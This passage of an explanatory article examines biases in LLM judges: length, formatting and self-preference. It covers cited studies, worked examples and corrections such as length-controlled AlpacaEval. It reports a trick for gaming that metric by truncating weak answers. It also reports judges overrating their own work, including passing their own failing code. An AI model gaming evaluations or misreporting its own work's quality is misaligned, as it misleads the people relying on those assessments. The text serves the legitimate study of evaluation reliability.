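a correlation of about 0.14. That is more than ten times the highest value that Norman and colleagues report. To get close to zero, the judge's disagreements with people would have to favour shorter answers, and that would itself be a bias. The right target for a judge is therefore the correlation in the human votes, which Norman and colleagues don't give, and it is probably above zero.

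The reported correlations are also closer to zero than chance would normally produce. Even if length had no effect, a correlation calculated from 2,391 pairs in two orders would typically differ from zero by 0.014 to 0.02. The correlations for all 21 judges are below 0.011, and 17 are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent, but values this small are still odd. A calculation error might explain them. If the recorded length difference kept its sign when the answers swapped places, a preference for longer answers would produce a positive correlation in one order and a negative one in the other, and the two would cancel. Norman and colleagues don't describe this step, so this is only a guess. Still, their result is a weak reason to stop testing for verbosity bias.

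Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 in their comparisons of news summaries. Two of their four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, are also among the 21. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge named a winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When Zarei and colleagues brought all the summaries to nearly the same length, the longer one still won 57% of the time, with a correlation of 0.16. Differences of a few words can hardly explain that, so length was probably a proxy for something else, such as which model wrote the summary or how many facts it included. This may also explain part of the original 74%. The study has no human labels, so it can't show how much of the preference was justified.

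The association is even larger in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' questions and then rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight and 0.59 more points on a five-point rubric. In simulated consultations, the difference in rank was between 1.7 and 3 places. The researchers compared answers to the same question judged by the same model and adjusted for each model's usual performance, so better models writing more doesn't fully explain the result.

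This still doesn't prove bias, because nobody assigned the lengths at random, and a model may write more on questions where it has more to say. The judges' criteria included completeness and verifiability, which are good reasons to reward an answer that covers more ground or explains where its claims come from. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no human ranking for comparison. The 1.31 places could be mostly bias or mostly a fair reward for better answers.

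Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges kept giving long medical answers high scores even when those answers were paired with unrelated questions. Useful detail cannot justify these scores, because the answers did not address the questions.

### The length-controlled win rate

A statistical correction can reduce the effect of length without new verdicts from the judge. The best-known one comes from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard popular in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gave the probability that each answer was better than one from a fixed baseline model. The model's win rate was the average of these probabilities. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. Developers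 could therefore raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. The baseline model beat its own standard answers 64% of the time when told to answer "with as much detail as possible", and 23% of the time when told to be concise.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They first fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict on each question from three terms. In simplified notation,

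P(model wins) = σ(a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · g)

where σ again turns a number into a probability, and

- a is the model's general advantage over the baseline,
- d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the typical size of such differences, and b is how strongly the verdict depends on length,
- g is how difficult the question is for the baseline, and c is how much that matters for this model.

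The function tanh flattens out towards 1, so going from much longer to very much longer adds little. The second step is to imagine that the two answers have the same length. Then d = 0 and tanh(0) = 0, so the length term disappears, and the length-controlled win rate is the average over all questions of

σ(a + c · g).

This example uses two questions and invented numbers. Let a = −0.4, so the model is somewhat worse than the baseline, and let b = 1. On the first question, the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one typical difference (tanh 1 = 0.76), and the difficulty term c · g is +0.8. On the second, its answer is longer by two typical differences (tanh 2 = 0.96), and the difficulty term is −0.8.

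| | First question | Second question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the length term | σ(−0.4 + 0.76 + 0.8) = 76% | σ(−0.4 + 0.96 − 0.8) = 44% | 60% |
| Length term set to zero | σ(−0.4 + 0.8) = 60% | σ(−0.4 − 0.8) = 23% | 42% |

The model appeared to beat the baseline, but after the correction it loses.

On the real leaderboard, the correction made win rates much less sensitive to instructions about length. Each cell gives the raw win rate in percent, then the length-controlled one:

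| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction about length | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The ranking of the models also changed. A 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose by 20 places, while several open models that wrote long answers fell by eight. Dubois and colleagues suspect that developers of open models had been optimising for the judge's bias towards length. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

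The length correction created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every bad answer down to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. The short answers all lose, so the regression attributes the losses to their length and predicts that the model would do well with longer answers. Doing this to GPT-4's outputs produced a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the controlled rate to 12.2% by adding a penalty that keeps the length coefficient b small unless the data strongly support a larger one.

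### When length carries quality

The more serious objection is that the correction can remove credit for real quality. The regression estimates b from ordinary answers, by checking whether a model wins more often on the questions where its answers are relatively long. If an assistant's answers about burns are longer when they need to include a warning to see a doctor, the regression attributes part of that warning's value to length and subtracts it.

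*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* gives this objection some empirical support. It splits the quality that judges reward into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected win rates through information mass, which suggests that much of what looks like verbosity bias is a preference for information. Its remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length instead of adjusting the verdicts afterwards.

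Judges can also be wrong to prefer the more informative answer. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, models judging answers about images tended to choose the more informative answer even when it was wrong about the picture. Their accuracy was above 65% on a test set where the more informative answer was misleading in about a third of the pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 favoured long answers that were wrong.

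Dubois and colleagues' best evidence for their length correction is that it brings the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. Arena voters presumably like fuller answers too, so agreement with them should have fallen if the correction had removed too much. This is reasonable evidence about rankings of general chatbots, but it doesn't show how much to correct for length when doctors read medical answers. The length-controlled win rate also estimates which model would be preferred if their answers were equally long, but the company's patients will get the new assistant's answers at the length it actually writes them.

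A company with expert labels doesn't have to choose between leaving length in and taking all of it out. It can fit the same regression to the experts' verdicts and treat only the difference between the judge's b and the experts' b as bias. In the example above, suppose the experts' b is 0.6 and the judge's is 1. Replacing the judge's value with the experts' gives

- σ(−0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.8) = 70% on the first question,
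- σ(−0.4 + 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8) = 35% on the second,

which is a win rate of 53%. The full correction said that the model loses, but this partial one has it narrowly winning.

With 500 expert labels, the company could measure the experts' b only to within roughly ±0.3. A b between 0.3 and 0.9 would put the win rate anywhere from 47% to 58%. The correction itself needs only a script, but knowing how much to correct can take more expert labels than the company planned to buy. The company can avoid this problem if the two assistants' answers are about equally long, or if the new one wins even with the length term set to zero.

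Another option is to control length before judging. Zarei and colleagues gave each model a target of a tenth of the article's length, counted the words with a script and sent the summary back for revision until it was within 10% of the target. Just asking for a certain length had worked poorly, with between 7% and 60% of first drafts in range, depending on the model. Revision eventually brought all but 4 of 800 summaries into range. This approach makes sense when the task has a natural length limit, as a summary does, but it means paying for more generated text, and revising a summary can change its content as well as its length. If a company forced both of its medical assistants to write 100 words, it would be evaluating different answers from the ones its users get.

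### Formatting

Chatbots usually format their answers with Markdown, which uses asterisks for bold text and hash signs for headings. For 50 questions, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content once in Markdown and once in plain prose. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts favoring the formatted version minus the share favoring the plain one.

| Judge | Formatting score, 50 pairs | Chose formatted / plain, 30 pairs |
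|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% / 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% / 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% / 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% / 40% |
| Two people | – | 57% / 43% |

The formatting score is larger than the padding score for every judge except Llama. Claude showed no preference for padding but a strong preference for formatting, so a judge's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on the other.

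The preference varied a lot by subject. On mathematics questions, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured plain prose, with a score of −0.45. Each result rests on only ten pairs, but the pattern makes sense, because numbered steps help in a calculation and would be strange in a short story. Some of the preference may therefore reflect a real advantage for readers.

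To check this, Soumik asked two people which version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%.

Two annotators are very few, and one of them was Soumik. Their individual rates were 63% and 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Other readers could easily have a stronger preference. Some judges also gave more extreme verdicts on these 30 pairs than on the full set. Llama, for example, scored 0.70 on them and 0.40 overall. Ordinary readers seem very unlikely to choose Markdown 97% of the time when the content is the same, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is very probably biased. Llama's rate was lower, at 73%, partly because the judges could declare a tie, whereas the annotators always picked a side.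 When Llama named a winner, it chose the formatted version about 96% of the time.

Formatting bias can easily decide a comparison between products. Suppose the company's new assistant writes bullet points and the old one writes prose, and their answers are equally good overall. On a third of the questions the content is practically the same, and the other two thirds split evenly. A judge with a formatting score of 0.72 that never calls a tie would choose the new assistant on 86% of the first group. Even if formatting had no effect on the rest, the new assistant would win

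⅓ × 86% + ⅔ × 50% = 62%

of all comparisons. Over 10,000 comparisons that would look like a decisive improvement, and judging each pair in both orders wouldn't change it.

### Removing the formatting before judging

Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither. The instruction costs nothing to add, but similar instructions to ignore the order of answers didn't stop Zheng and colleagues' judges from changing their verdicts when the order changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown but didn't remove it.

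Stripping the markup takes a short script and no additional judge calls. It works well for bold type and headings, but a table turns into a string of numbers, and code in some languages stops working when it loses its indentation. Bullet points without their markers become disconnected fragments, which read worse than sentences written as prose. A script could therefore replace a bias towards the new assistant with a bias against it. Having a model rewrite both answers in the same style avoids the fragments, but it adds a model call for each answer and may change the content.

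Dubois and colleagues suggest extending the AlpacaEval regression with a term for features such as lists, which would adjust for formatting without changing the answers. This has the same weakness as the length correction. If an assistant uses lists mainly where they help, the regression will subtract some of that benefit.

Whether formatting should count depends on what the company is deciding. If patients will read the answers in an app that displays lists properly, a clear layout is part of the product, and the company only needs to check whether the judge gives it more weight than patients do. If the company wants to know which assistant gives safer advice, layout shouldn't count. It could then have the judge compare all 10,000 pairs again with the markup removed, which would add $150 to the $2,650 bill. If the new assistant wins both times, the company can be fairly confident that the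 assistant's bullet points didn't decide the result. If the winner changes, experts should read some of the pairs whose verdicts differ to see whether the formatting biased the judge or removing the markup damaged the answers.

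## How strongly judges favour their own answers

Even with the order balanced and the markup stripped, the company's comparison can go wrong if the judge is the same model that wrote some of the answers. Suppose the new medical assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the old one runs on an unrelated model, and the company uses Sol as its judge. If Sol picks the new assistant in 65% of pairs, the company can't tell from that figure alone whether the new answers are better or Sol is overrating its own work.

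Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. The term doesn't imply that the judge recognises them, and in most of the experiments below nobody told it who wrote what. Two other things are easily mistaken for self-preference:

- The judge's own answers may be better. If physicians would choose Sol's answers 65% of the time, so should Sol.
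- The judge may be lenient with everyone. A judge that gives its own answers 9 out of 10 isn't favouring them if it also gives 9 to similar answers from other models.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the own-answer win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's. Suppose a judge ranks four answers, including its own, to each of two questions, and puts its own first on one and second on the other. Its answers beat all three competitors on the first question and two of three on the second, for a win rate of 5/6, or 83%. Leniency can't raise this figure, because praising every answer leaves the order unchanged. But better answers can, so the 83% may reflect the quality of the judge's answers rather than bias.

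A better test keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

own-answer advantage = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

If three outside judges rank an answer second, third and fourth, for an average of 3, and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the answer's advantage is two places. A strong answer gets good ranks from every judge, so its quality cancels out in the comparison. This works only if the outside judges are right on average. If the model ranked its own answer higher because of a real merit that the others missed, the measure would count the difference as bias.

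When the right verdicts are known, there is no need to trust other judges. The false-pass ratio looks only at criteria that an answer fails, and asks how often the judge passes them anyway:

false-pass ratio = false-pass rate on own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria and it wrongly marks 10 of those criteria (20%) as met. Unrelated models' answers fail 100 criteria, and it wrongly marks 10 of those (10%) as met. The ratio of the two rates is 2. A judge that wrongly passed 20% of the failures in both groups would make more errors but have a ratio of 1.

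| Measure | Can a better answer raise it? | Can general leniency raise it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-answer win rate | Yes | No | One judge |
| Own-answer advantage in rank | Only if outside judges underrate the answer | No | Several judges |
| False-pass ratio | Not directly, though a better model's errors may be harder to spot | No | Criteria with known verdicts |

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

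In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, eight models ranked one another's answers to 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical AI service. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers without names and in random order, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them with no ties. The study covers 13,760 judgments, including those from 200 simulated consultations and two additional checks.

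On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer, out of a possible seven places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, but to very different degrees. The average ranks in this table follow from the study's published figures:

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from outside judges | Own-answer advantage | Own-answer win rate | Own score minus outside score |
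|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
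| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Sol is the most worrying case because it put its own answers near the top of the field, while the other judges put them slightly below the middle. A benchmark that used Sol as its only judge would therefore make an average model look like one of the best. This could easily happen, as Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking.

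The other columns show that raw win rates and scores can be misleading measures of self-preference. Qwen 3.5 picks its own answers in only 30% of the comparisons that involve them, but outside judges would have picked them even less often. Terra scores its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges do, yet ranks them more than two places higher. Its raw scores don't show this self-preference because it gives every model low scores.

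Without a finished physician review, the study can't show whether an individual judge is closer to medical opinion than its rivals are. The average across judges is stronger evidence of bias. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so if all eight judges agreed with the same panel of physicians, their own-answer win rates would average 50%. They averaged 65%, so even if physicians shared Sol's preference for its own answers, they would have to disagree with some of the other judges.

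That calculation also gives a slightly smaller estimate of the bias. An excess of 15 percentage points over seven competitors is about 1.07 places, compared with the reported 1.22. The reported figure is larger because each outside judge ranks its own answer too high, which makes the others look slightly worse than they are.

The advantage also has a ceiling that depends on how good the answers are. Outside judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of 2.0, so its advantage could be only about 1 even if it ranked itself first every time, and it scored 0.97. A judge that always favoured its own answers would get nearly the same score as a fair one that correctly recognised Opus's answers as the best every time. The figure is therefore not enough to distinguish bias from accurate judgement, and it doesn't show that Opus is three times fairer than Sol.

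### What didn't remove the preference

The advantage judges gave their own answers barely changed when Ansari and colleagues removed the five scoring criteria, which might have rewarded certain styles. For 100 of the questions, they asked only for a ranking by overall quality, and the average advantage was 1.26 places. The rankings with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs, and most of the disagreement was about answers of similar quality.

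Showing the models' names also made little difference. On 200 questions, the average advantage was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Hiding names is a sensible precaution, but it did not remove the bias here. Something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses, must be enough to cause it.

The preference also did not clearly depend on the medical specialty, which mattered far less than the choice of judge. The preference ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could easily produce with this many specialties.

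In the simulated consultations, the eight models played the doctor and a ninth model played the patient. The judges ranked each conversation as a whole, cut off after two, four, six or eight turns. The average advantage was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer. It is not clear why the advantage was smaller. The consultations also contained the patient's words, and the task and material differed from those of the single questions.

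Qwen 3.5 shows why a win rate alone isn't enough to measure a judge's bias towards its own answers. Its consultations ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight, while its own-answer win rate fell from 73% to 30%. Most of that fall reflected worse consultations. At all four lengths, Qwen 3.5 still ranked its own consultations higher than the outside judges did, by 0.38 to 0.62.

Each model wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked it once, so some of the differences between judges may not repeat exactly, but they are too large for noise to explain most of them. The company with the medical assistants could run a similar test by giving its 10,000 pairs to an unrelated judge, which would cost another $150 at the earlier price. If Sol chose the new assistant 65% of the time and the unrelated judge chose it 52% of the time, the company would know that its result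 depends heavily on the judge. It would still need expert labels, ideally on pairs where the two judges disagree, to decide which judge is right.

### Failures that a program can confirm

Outside judges are fallible, so it helps to study criteria whose correct verdict is certain. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* does this with 12 models that act as both writers and judges. One of its test sets, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". For another, LiveCodeBench, the researchers turned 5,685 software tests from 177 of its programming problems into yes-or-no criteria. They asked each judge whether a model's code would pass each test, and ran the code to get the correct verdict.

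On code, eight of the 12 judges had a false-pass ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, by far the highest. The researchers took comparison answers only from models outside the judge's family, so bias towards related models couldn't lower the ratio.

A ratio of 20 sounds like a nearly useless judge, but GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12, with 97% of its verdicts correct. This table shows the rates behind some of the ratios. The last column estimates how far self-preference alone would raise a model's own pass rate:

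| Judge | Wrongly passed, own failures | Wrongly passed, unrelated models' failures | Ratio | Gap | Added to own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 points | 1.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 points | 2.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 16 points | 2.9 points |
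| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 point | −0.2 points |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku both wrongly passed 38% of their own failures, but their ratios differ by a factor of 12 because GPT-5 wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. With a denominator that small, tiny changes have a large effect on the ratio. GPT-5's ratio would have been 13 if the denominator had been 2.9%, and 43 if it had been 0.9%.

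Conversely, the ratio can understate the bias of a judge that wrongly passes many answers. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 58% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could have been at most about 1.7, even if it had passed all of its own. Its actual ratio was only 1.3, but the gap between its two rates is the second largest in the table.

The effect on a model's score also depends on how many tests its code failed. GPT-5's code failed only 337. If GPT-5 had judged these as strictly as it judged unrelated models' code, it would have wrongly passed about 6 of them instead of 128. The extra 122 passes, out of 5,685 tests, added 2.1 percentage points to its score. Haiku's code failed 1,042 tests, so a smaller difference in strictness added 2.9 points. These estimates ignore correct code that the judges wrongly failed, but they show that a ratio of 20 doesn't mean 20 times the effect on the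 score. GPT-5 is still a poor choice for finding bugs in its own code, since it missed more than a third of the failures.

In the code results, GPT-5's failures may have been harder for any judge to catch, because a strong programmer's mistakes can be subtle while a weak model's are obvious. This explains part of the ratio, which drops from 20 to 6.2 when GPT-5 is compared only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly close competitor at writing code. On the 209 tests that both models' code failed, the ratio is 5.5, with a margin from 3.1 to 12.8, so GPT-5 still missed its own failures several times as often as Sonnet's. It may have repeated the misreading that caused the bug, but the user gets a wrong verdict either way.

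On IFEval, the preference was much weaker. Ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its answers failed only 32 criteria, and it wrongly marked 7 of those as passed, too few for a firm conclusion. Judges probably have less room to overrate an answer when checking whether a text contains a comma than when checking whether a long program handles an unusual input.

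### HealthBench scores

HealthBench is closer to the company's problem because its criteria concern medical conversations, but a program can't check the verdicts on most of them. So the same researchers used the majority vote of five models from different families as a reference. For each judge, they calculated how far its score for a model differed from the reference, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency. If a judge scores models 5 points too high on average but itself 9 points too high, its self-preference is 4 points.

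Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The shifts for the other ten judges ranged from −2.1 to +2.6. After allowing for their usual strictness, five of the 12 judges rated themselves below the reference score. The claim of "up to 10 points" is therefore accurate, but the figure comes from a small model that few people would choose to judge medical advice.

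Even a 4.6-point shift could reverse the order of two closely matched models. In this study it didn't change which model ranked first, because GPT-5 led the next model by about 8 points on the reference scores. The shift may be somewhat underestimated, since one of the five reference judges, GPT-oss-120B, also comes from OpenAI. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without OpenAI models, GPT-5's false-pass ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

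In conversations about when to refer someone for emergency care, judging its own answer raised a model's odds of giving an undeserved favourable verdict about twice as much as in conversations without a labelled theme. That estimate is imprecise, but a company whose assistant has to recognise emergencies shouldn't rely on an average over all criteria.

On IFEval, judges favoured their own answers significantly more in pairwise comparisons than when they scored answers separately or checked them against a rubric. Seeing two answers side by side may make it easier for a judge to recognise its own. The comparison covered only open models, because running GPT-5 and the Claude models in every format would have cost too much. Lower self-preference is a reason to use rubrics, but in *JudgmentBench* pairwise comparisons recovered the intended quality of legal answers much better than rubric scores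 did.

### Answers of equal quality

Another way to make sure a judge isn't favouring its own answers just because they are better is to compare them only with equally good ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 everyday questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10 on five qualities. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

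Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, judging each pair in both orders. A win counted only if the judge chose its own answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, did so on 74.1% of pairs. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave it pairs of equally good answers by two other models, picked one of the two in advance, and counted how often LongCat chose that one in both orders. It did so 43.4% of the time, so LongCat's self-preference was 74.1 − 43.4 = 30.7 percentage points.

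That was the highest figure among the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points: it chose its own answer on 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. This seems to contradict Ansari and colleagues, who found that every judge favoured itself.

Much of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Either of the two other answers could be the one picked in advance, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change with the order, but not for the judge's preferences in style. If LongCat writes long answers and also prefers long answers from anybody, it will often choose its own, and the calculation will count this as self-preference. Similarly, Claude could score −22.9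 if it writes short answers but prefers fuller ones. Yang and colleagues argue that the baseline removes the effect of such preferences, but to do that they would need to check how often other judges choose LongCat's answer in the same pairs, as Ansari and colleagues' measure does.

The paired answers may not be very equal in quality either. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 allowed within a pair. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. That is fairly good, since the researchers had chosen close cases, but a model's answers could still be consistently a little better or worse than their supposed equals. The main results held when the researchers tightened or loosened the tolerance.

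The human check also reduces the saving. Yang and colleagues report that scoring 2,000 answers by machine cost $77.81, and estimate that having three people score each answer would cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the same rates, the experts' work on 1,000 answers would cost $2,500 to $3,750. Measuring self-preference this way therefore costs about half as much as using people throughout, compared with one or two per cent as much if the check is left out. The saving would grow if others could reuse the method without repeating the check.

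Three models took part in both this study and the one on rubrics, and none behaved consistently:

| Judge | Preference on equal pairs | Shift in own HealthBench score | False-pass ratio on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −22.9 points | +1.5 points | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18.1 points | −2.1 points | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +15.2 points | −1.1 points | 1.03 |

The methods differ too much to tell how much of this difference comes from the task and how much from the measurement. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's harsh judgments of its own answers to household questions are not a good reason for a team to pick it as an impartial judge of code.

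### Are more capable models fairer?

There is little sign that a model's accuracy as a judge is related to how strongly it favours its own answers. Yang and colleagues tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. LongCat was the most accurate, with 87% correct, and also had the strongest self-preference. Grok 4 Fast got 85% right, and its self-preference was only 3.5 points, which was not reliably different from zero. Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and self-preference, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.17, far too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The quality of a model's own answers wasn't clearly related to its self-preference either.

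A judge can score near zero because it is guessing, not because it is fair. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no self-preference, but it picked the clearly better answer only 51% of the time and chose its own answer in both orders on less than 1% of equal pairs, so it was practically guessing. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking also did little better than chance on the easy pairs, which is surprising for such strong reasoning models. The prompt required a single-letter reply, which may have suited them badly, so their negative scores probably mean little.

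*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high increased its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also increased its false-pass ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. A more accurate judge wrongly passes fewer answers in general, which shrinks the ratio's denominator, so the ratio can rise even if the judge overlooks fewer of its own failures than before. The result is a good reason not to expect reasoning to remove self-preference, but weaker evidence that reasoning causes it.

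### A model's work against better human work

Most of these experiments compare models with one another, but a company deciding whether to automate a job needs to compare a model's work with an employee's. The research group Epoch AI has been testing this on its own tasks, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean and simple one.

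*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title. None met Epoch's standard for employees, and the models preferred their own output to human versions that the people doing the work considered better. This is a more serious error than favouring their own answer over an equally good one, and it shows that current models still have this problem.

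The finding could reflect self-preference in the strict sense, a general preference for machine-written work, or a different idea of what makes a good chart or research plan. Showing the same pairs to a model that produced neither version would help distinguish these explanations. If that model chose the human work, the first model's choice would be hard to explain except as self-preference. If it also chose the machine's work, replacing the judge with another model wouldn't protect the employee from an unfair comparison.

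## Why judges favour their own answers and those of related models

The remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. If a judge favours its own text because it can tell who wrote it, disguising the text should help. If it misses an error because it made the same error as a writer, a disguise is useless, and only a judge with different weaknesses will catch it. There are four main explanations, and all of them may be partly true:

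| Explanation | When a stranger's answer closely resembles the judge's own | When somebody rewords the judge's answer but keeps its content |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the judge detects its own text and favours it | Favours it only if it mistakes the answer for its own | Preference falls |
| Familiarity: the judge favours text that it finds predictable | Favours it | Preference falls if the new wording is less predictable |
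| Shared blind spots: the judge repeats the writer's error | Favours it if it contains the same error | Preference stays |
| Shared taste: the judge favours a style or kind of evidence that it also produces | Favours it | Preference falls only if the rewording removes those features |

### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries, one of which the model had written. In separate calls, they asked the model which summary was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

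They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a version was at identifying its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This also held when the training and test articles came from different news sources.

Improved writing can't explain the trend, because the judges didn't prefer summaries written by the fine-tuned versions. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of summaries, and found the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The link therefore isn't peculiar to recognition training, but the two could still have a common cause. For example, recognition training made the models more confident in their pairwise choices,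 which could raise both scores. Panickssery and colleagues themselves say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

More direct evidence comes from disguising the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give their reasons. They looked at pairs of answers in which the judge's own was wrong and the competitor's was right. When another model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, the judges became worse at identifying their own answers and chose the competitor's correct answer more often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer, and people who compared 500 examples rated the original and edited versions equally good.

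Replacing two words with synonyms hardly changes an argument, so superficial cues clearly affect the judge's preference. But the experiment can't establish whether the judge favours its own text because it recognises it or because the wording is familiar, since an unexpected synonym also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

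perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one half, the text's perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token a quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model produced it by choosing likely tokens.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared the verdicts of six open chatbots with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Four of the six favoured the answer that was more predictable to them (lower in perplexity) more strongly than people did. Four also showed about the same pattern whether or not they had written one of the answers, so authorship seemed to matter only because a model's own text is familiar to it. The six were weak models from 2023. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but its perplexities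 weren't available, so the study couldn't test this explanation on it.

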